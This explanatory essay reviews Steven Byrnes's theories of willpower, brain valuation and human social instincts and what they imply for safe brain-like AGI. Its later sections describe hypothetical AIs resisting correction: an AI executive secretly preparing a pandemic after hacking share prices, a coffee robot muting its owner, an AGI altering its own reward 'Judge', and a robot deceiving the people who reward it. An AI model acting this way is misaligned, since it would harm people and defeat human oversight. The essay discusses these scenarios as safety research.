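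Alexander's next example was people who know that flying is safe but are still afraid of it. Byrnes suggested that a learned predictor, probably in the amygdala, associates flying with mortal danger, and that people have no direct control over it, so knowing that flying is safe isn't enough to stop the fear. They can influence the predictor a little by thinking about the flight differently, or retrain it through exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly faces the thing they fear. The fear comes from a conflict between two things the person has learned, so explaining it doesn't require a division between a rational cortex and a primitive brainstem.

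The hardest example for Byrnes to explain was an itch during meditation. Alexander said that resisting it doesn't feel like looking for new ways to describe the plan, and that he has to keep making an effort long after he has run out of them. Byrnes replied that the brainstem detects itches, pokes and sudden noises directly and forces the cortex to pay attention, perhaps by releasing acetylcholine there. "Effort" might then just be doing something that takes concentration and feels unpleasant. This plausibly explains why an itch is so hard to ignore, but it also means that some willpower involves holding on to a thought, not reframing it. The popular picture is also partly right in this case, since the brainstem does interfere with what the person is trying to do.

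Alexander thought it mattered that meditating has a long chain of reasons behind it and scratching has none. Byrnes asked him to imagine an itch that made his whole body hurt for 30 seconds whenever he scratched it. He would need willpower not to scratch, although avoiding pain is no nobler than relieving an itch. This is a good counterexample to the idea that people need willpower only when a noble motive conflicts with a base one.

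### Brain scans of patient and impatient choices

Studies of how people choose between money now and more money later test more directly whether the brain has separate systems for impulse and patience. Many people prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow, but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. Economists often model this by valuing a reward u at u if it comes immediately and at βδᵗu if it comes after t days. The factor δ reduces the value a little more with each day of waiting, and β reduces the value of any delayed reward.

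If β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, δ is 1, then $11 tomorrow is worth only $7.70 today, so the person prefers $10 today. When both payments are a year further away, the $11 is worth $7.70 and the $10 is worth $7, so the person prefers the $11.

Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues proposed in 2004 that β and δ reflect separate brain systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller sum of money and a larger one paid at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates from the same day to six weeks later. When one payment was available that day, the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and several connected areas were more active. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. When people turned down immediate money, these lateral areas were more active than the areas that responded to immediacy. The researchers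 concluded that an impulsive limbic system competes with a patient prefrontal one.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, rejected this conclusion. Their participants chose between $20 immediately and a delayed sum of between $20.25 and $110, with delays from six hours to 180 days. They described each person's choices with the formula

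SV = 1 / (1 + kD)

Here SV is the value of a delayed reward as a fraction of its immediate value, D is the delay in days, and k measures impatience. The most patient participant had a k of 0.0005 and preferred $21 in a month to $20 now. The most impulsive participant had a k of 0.1189, which makes $68 in a month worth about $15 now.

They then scanned the ten participants whose preferences were stable. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed the value that each person placed on the delayed sum. McClure's team had assigned these areas to the impulsive system. Because the immediate reward was always $20, the areas could not have been responding only to immediate rewards. Their activity also did not discount delayed money more steeply than the person's choices did. The median difference between the k that best fitted the brain activity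 and the k that fitted the choices was −0.0009, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Kable and Glimcher accepted the earlier observation that immediate money produces more activity in these areas, but they attributed it to people valuing immediate money more. McClure's team had tried to rule this out by adjusting for value, but they assumed that money loses value at a constant 7.5% a week. A constant rate leaves out the special value of immediate rewards, which is what the two teams disagreed about. Kable and Glimcher's 2007 study was also limited, because it included no choices between two delayed rewards and scanned only people with stable preferences.

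Later evidence mostly supports a shared system for value. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024) combined the results of many experiments and found that choosing the earlier reward involved largely the same areas as tracking a reward's value. It found no area consistently more active when people chose the later reward. There is also behavioral evidence against two competing systems. In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Kenway Louie gave ten people hundreds of choices, and the results differed significantly from what models of inner conflict predict.

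The lateral prefrontal cortex still seems to contribute to decisions about whether to wait for a reward. *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network* (2023) trained a program to tell from brain activity whether people had chosen immediate or delayed money. The program was right 76% of the time, using activity in areas associated with self-control as well as value. McClure's team had suggested that the lateral areas might encourage patience by helping people imagine future benefits, which is close to what Byrnes means by reframing.

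The scans are therefore evidence against separate scales of value for impulse and patience. But a single scale wouldn't show that values originate below the cortex, because brain activity that tracks a value can't show how the person came to have it. The medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate areas are also part of the cortex, and the ventral striatum belongs to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem.

### Pride and plans about oneself

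In 2021, Byrnes treated self-reflective thoughts as an important special case of a plan's consequences. He later made them central to his explanation of willpower in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a 2024 series of posts, and in a summary that he revised up to June 2026. The newer explanation starts from the fact that when hunger competes with sleepiness, the stronger feeling usually wins, but the hunger striker's desires for food and freedom don't compete on equal terms. The striker uses much more intelligence and foresight to pursue freedom than to get food. Strikers who make a public promise or arrange things so that they can't easily give in almost always do so to keep the strike going, not to make themselves eat.

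Byrnes's explanation is that people have to think about themselves and what they might do later in order to plan to restrain themselves. In most people, thoughts about themselves are strongly associated with thoughts of how they would look to someone else, which trigger social instincts such as pride. A plan to control oneself therefore becomes more attractive if other people would admire its goal. Hunger can make food very attractive, but it doesn't usually make anyone proud of a plan to weaken their own resolve.

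This improves on the 2021 explanation, which relied mainly on how long different searches last, because it also explains why people make commitments in support of some desires and not others. A brain-stimulation study, *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020), supports part of the new explanation. Its results suggest that this region, toward the back of the brain, helps people wait for larger rewards by strengthening their focus on their own future. That fits the idea that patience depends on thoughts about oneself, but it doesn't show that pride makes those thoughts effective.

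Private resolutions are harder to interpret. If someone quits smoking without telling anyone, Byrnes could say that they still imagine how they would look to a person they admire. Since almost anyone can imagine an audience, only an independent measure of pride could show when he is wrong.

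## What follows for giving an AGI its motives

Byrnes says little about AGI design in the 2021 essay. He explains what his view implies for it in an earlier review of Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* and in a later series on "brain-like AGI", his name for an AGI built on the brain's principles. If reason doesn't produce motives, such an AGI wouldn't become kind by becoming intelligent. Engineers who left out the "lizard brain" to avoid aggression would also leave out the source of kindness.

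Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and good character in people either. He gives two brilliant people as examples, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was a good person as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he despises. Two examples can't settle the question, but even if the traits were correlated in people, he would hesitate to assume the same of an AGI, which might have ten times as many neurons as fit in a skull.

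### Hawkins's map and Byrnes's Judge

Hawkins wants to leave out the old brain. He thinks engineers can build an AGI by copying the neocortex's learning algorithm, and he doesn't think it would endanger humanity. He argues that the neocortex's model of the world is like a map, which people can use for good or ill but which has no goals of its own. A machine would have only the goals its designers deliberately gave it, and he sees no reason why they would design one that obeyed its first instruction and ignored the rest. To resist people, it would also need control of most of the world's communications, production and transportation, or some means of blackmail such as nuclear weapons. He expects ordinary precautions to prevent that.

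Byrnes agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. But people will want machines that have goals. Hawkins says nobody would want to send robotic construction workers to Mars and find them lying in the sun. Such machines therefore need a part that does the job the old brain does in Hawkins's story about the tigers. Byrnes calls this part the "Judge". The learning part of the machine comes up with ideas, and the Judge scores them as good or bad.

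If the Judge were itself an intelligent agent that understood the world, it would need motives too, and the engineers would still have to work out how to supply them. Byrnes therefore assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program that people write. He doesn't know what code would make a robot want to build a Mars colony, and he found no answer in Hawkins's book.

The Judge also has to score ideas it can't understand. Suppose the robot needs a lubricant for a gear in a machine that will make oxygen for the colony. Byrnes thinks value would have to spread backward from the goal:

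1. The Judge already scores the colony as good, by some method that nobody has worked out.
2. The robot thinks of a plan in which an oxygen machine supports the colony, and the Judge stores the "oxygen machine" pattern as good.
3. The gear gains value through its connection with the oxygen machine, and the lubricant through its connection with the gear.
4. The robot can now look for a lubricant without keeping the whole chain of reasons in mind.

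A chess program learns to assign a high value to a strong pawn structure in much the same way. This process makes intelligent planning possible, but the robot also ends up acting on a growing set of learned values that nobody programmed.

### How the scoring can go wrong

Byrnes describes two kinds of failure. In one, "outer misalignment", the scoring rule doesn't capture what people meant. He imagines an AI chief executive whose shareholders threaten to sue unless its Judge counts only a higher share price as good. For a year or two it makes excellent business decisions while working out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. It also secretly prepares a pandemic so that nobody can reverse the change. A better goal would help, but a simple Judge could hold only a rough approximation of it, and a capable machine might satisfy that approximation in ways nobody wanted.

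In "inner misalignment", the learned values drift away from the scores the Judge would give if it saw the results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, who now wants to thwart the old brain that helped give him his motives. The example doesn't quite fit, because on Byrnes's account a conflict like Hawkins's may be between two innate drives, with no drift. The program that learns to head right instead of collecting coins is a clearer example.

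An AGI might also change the Judge. In Byrnes's model, someone could have the thought "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem". The hardwired circuits have no concept of surgery or of themselves, so they would evaluate it by its scorecard, like any other thought. If it got positive valence, the person would go ahead. The plan needed that positive valence to survive, so Byrnes doesn't regard this as the cortex outwitting the Steering Subsystem. He compares the two subsystems to connected gears in one machine.

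Byrnes agreed with a reader of *Inner alignment in the brain* who worried that a much stronger neocortex would find a way around the rest of the brain. He expects that, without careful effort, an AGI's values will lock in once its learning part is clever enough to undermine the part that scores it. Engineers might then be unable to correct a mistake.

Byrnes uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why a machine might ignore later instructions even though nobody designed it to. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. Its Judge still scores plans by whether the coffee arrives, so switching off the microphone scores higher than hearing the new instruction. A better goal would be to fetch coffee unless told otherwise, but engineers don't know how to install a goal that precisely.

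Hawkins also expects safety features, like the system that brakes a car before it hits an obstacle. Byrnes favors them too, but a simple module that stops a robot from copying its own code won't work for long if the robot wants to copy itself and is much more intelligent than the module. The robot would have to want the module to work, which again depends on its motives.

These replies explain why a machine might resist people more fully than whether it could gain enough power to succeed. The share-price story illustrates how it might gain that power, but not how likely that is.

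### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes describes two ways to give an AGI better motives in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (last revised January 2026). For a "controlled AGI", engineers would decide what it should want, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and choose its rewards and training to produce that motive. For a "social-instinct AGI", they would work out which innate drives lie behind human compassion and morality, edit them, and install them. The AGI would then form its own goals, and people would trust it because they understood where those goals came from.

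Byrnes wants researchers to work on both controlled AGI and AGI with social instincts, partly because engineers could combine the two approaches. He is relatively more optimistic about social instincts because they lead to kindness in people at least some of the time, while there is no example in nature of a controlled AGI.

The human example is only partly reassuring, because an AGI would differ from a human. It probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists might understand only the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behavior, so engineers could copy only that part. Engineers would also want to remove rage and the lust for power. Byrnes thinks they could turn down the pleasure people take in an enemy's misfortune without losing compassion for friends, but he expects side effects, and other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.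 So engineers couldn't argue that the AGI would be decent because most people are. They would need a theory of how instincts and experience together produce moral intuitions, which Byrnes says has yet to be written.

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need both suitable instincts and suitable experience, so the popular shortcut of raising it in a loving human family would not be enough. He notes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that somebody often lost a limb. Children respond to kindness as they do because of how they are built. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that a machine built to maximize paperclips would still do so after a loving childhood.

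He also doubts that childhood would have a lasting effect by itself. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its training and might lose what it learned early, much as children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them. But he accepts that people from different cultures end up with different moral ideas. An AGI's early desires could also matter if it acted irreversibly while still young, or edited its own code to preserve them.

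Raising an AGI at human speed could be impractical as well. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips run about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running its algorithms in parallel, the AGI could think 1,000 times faster than a person and get 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of live conversation would then take up most of the training time, and developers who skipped them would have an advantage. He suggests that an AGI might learn mostly from sped-up videos, labeled to show which people deserve admiration.

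### Compassion and pride

To build a social-instinct AGI, someone would first have to explain the instincts. In comments on the 2021 essay, Byrnes said he had seen no satisfying account of them and had only vague ideas himself. They are hard to explain because, as with the mouse's escape from dark blobs, the genome can't specify in advance which pattern of cortical activity will mean that a friend is upset.

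He proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose someone notices a colleague named Zoe:

1. Hardwired detectors for faces, voices and so on set off a signal that the brain is thinking of another person. Learned predictors can also set it off when Zoe is only in the person's imagination.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal makes the cortex stop attending to the person's own bodily feelings.
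3. The cortex is still thinking about Zoe, so any feelings it now represents are the ones it associates with her. Predictors that learned from the person's own pleasure and displeasure respond to hers.
4. Hardwired circuits turn this response into positive or negative valence, depending on whether Zoe registers as a friend or an enemy and how important the encounter seems.

Byrnes doesn't give a formula, but a simple version of the last step would be

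R = a × f × p

Here p is how good Zoe seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a measures how much is at stake. With invented numbers, if Zoe is a friend (f = 1) in pain (p = −2) and a is 1, then R is −2. The person finds her pain unpleasant to think about, so helping her becomes attractive. If she is also the person's boss, which raises a to 2, R is −4. If she is an enemy (f = −1), R is positive and the person enjoys her pain.

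Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want admiration. Eye contact sets off the detectors strongly, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. So when Zoe looks someone in the eye, the circuit in that person's brain often responds to how she feels while she is thinking about them, and they learn to want her to feel good about them. This could also explain why some people crave admiration but have little compassion. If they react strongly to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room, the circuit will mostly lead them to seek approval.

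In late 2025, he divided the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward in *Social drives 1*.

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person isn't thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

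An AGI with Sympathy Reward alone might not be safe. Sympathy makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, so people can feel better by helping, by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, an enemy, or less than human. Sympathy even gives people a motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against that person's wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this, because people like to imagine others admiring them for being considerate. He also uses Approval Reward to explain the pride that supports willpower.

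A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a wish for approval can't explain how people first came to punish those who break norms, because nobody would expect to win approval that way until punishment was already common. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at those who make their lives worse. Everyone then learns that anger at an act shows disapproval of it, so getting angry at a liar becomes a way to impress a friend who values honesty. The reader found this plausible, but wanted to know how the brain decides who counts as an enemy.

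That part of the theory is especially uncertain. Byrnes says nobody, as far as he knows, has found the neurons that would track friends and enemies. Rats will free a trapped companion if they feel friendly toward it, but he admits a simpler mechanism might explain this, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. His theory does propose a circuit for the innate reactions behind the love of justice, which the scorecard needed but lacked, though nobody has observed that circuit.

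The Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* supports Byrnes's choice of what to study. Its writer, who works on the brain, also thinks it is important for AI researchers to learn about the brain's built-in training signals. His support is welcome, but it isn't an independent test, since he had proposed something similar years earlier.

### Whether Approval Reward would work in a machine

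Rewarding a robot for good behavior wouldn't give it Approval Reward. Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button when they notice that a robot has followed the rules. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he predicts that the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, and would deceive them when deception worked better. Human Approval Reward also responds to private thoughts. People can feel ashamed of a plan nobody else knows about, because their own brain scores the thought.

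Readers also pointed out that an AGI might get approval by fooling people or by modifying itself, or that it might care no more about human approval than people care what birds think of their lunch. Byrnes replied that he had strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an AGI but couldn't prove that it wouldn't. The answer would depend on design details that nobody has worked out. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he now treats both reward function design and the study of human social instincts as research priorities.

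### Trained judges, tools and language models

One reader of the Hawkins review suggested that the Judge could be a neural network trained to recognize patterns, which could be quite sophisticated without having motives of its own. Byrnes was open to this, but asked what the engineers would train it on, and whether they would just give it 5,000 examples of an AI accepting correction and 5,000 of one resisting it. The suggestion weakens his assumption that the Judge has to be simple. Developers of language models already train networks on people's ratings of answers and use the networks' scores as rewards. But such a network can misjudge situations unlike its examples, and a capable AGI might look for those situations.

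Another reader asked why engineers needed a Judge at all, since a learning system without one might be a perfect tool. Byrnes was enamored of this idea for a month or two. He gave it up partly because he came to doubt that it was as safe as he had thought, and partly because people will want robots that act. He also thinks a system needs rewards to learn how to think through hard problems. Prediction can't teach it which strategy to use, because the prediction "I will break this problem into parts" comes true whenever the system acts on it, whether or not that helps.

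Developers first train today's language models to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and then usually train them further with reinforcement learning. The rewards may depend on which answers people prefer, or on automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. When a model behaves considerately, it may be partly because it learned from that text to imitate considerate people.

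Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who do have it. This is compatible with his account of human motives, since the innate drives of the people who wrote the text still shaped what the model learned. But it limits what his account implies for AI, because developers can get kind behavior from a machine without knowing how to write the drives that produce kindness in people.

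Some researchers expect the kindness to break down in a much more capable model, while others see it as a reason for hope. Byrnes says he can't tell who is right, and stays out of the debate because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He thinks an AI can get its abilities by imitating people, by using knowledge that designers build in, or by learning to choose actions for their results. In his view, imitation and built-in knowledge can't take it far beyond what people already know. AlphaZero learned from results, teaching itself to play Go better than any human, and Byrnes calls it a "scary maximizer". He expects an AI that can found and run innovative companies to need the same kind of learning.

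Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models already looks too strong, because models that began by imitating text have since made discoveries of their own. He could reply that reinforcement learning made those discoveries possible. But then an AI can start by imitating humans and still learn from results, which makes his contrast between language models and AGI less sharp.

In a related objection, a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) suggested that reinforcement learning might make language models much better at pursuing goals while the goals stayed human-like, because the models had first learned to imitate people. The commenter also noted that Byrnes doesn't expect this kind of training to produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, or to be safe if it did.

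That year, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, an interviewer surprised by how capable and friendly the coding assistant Claude Code had become asked Byrnes about his high estimate of the danger. They discussed the idea that reinforcement learning adds only a "thin layer" of choosing actions for their results. If the layer is thin, a model's friendliness is weak evidence about an AGI that gets most of its abilities from reward. As the layer thickens, that friendliness becomes stronger evidence against Byrnes's expectation of ruthlessness, but the model's behavior also depends more on the scoring rules he warns about.
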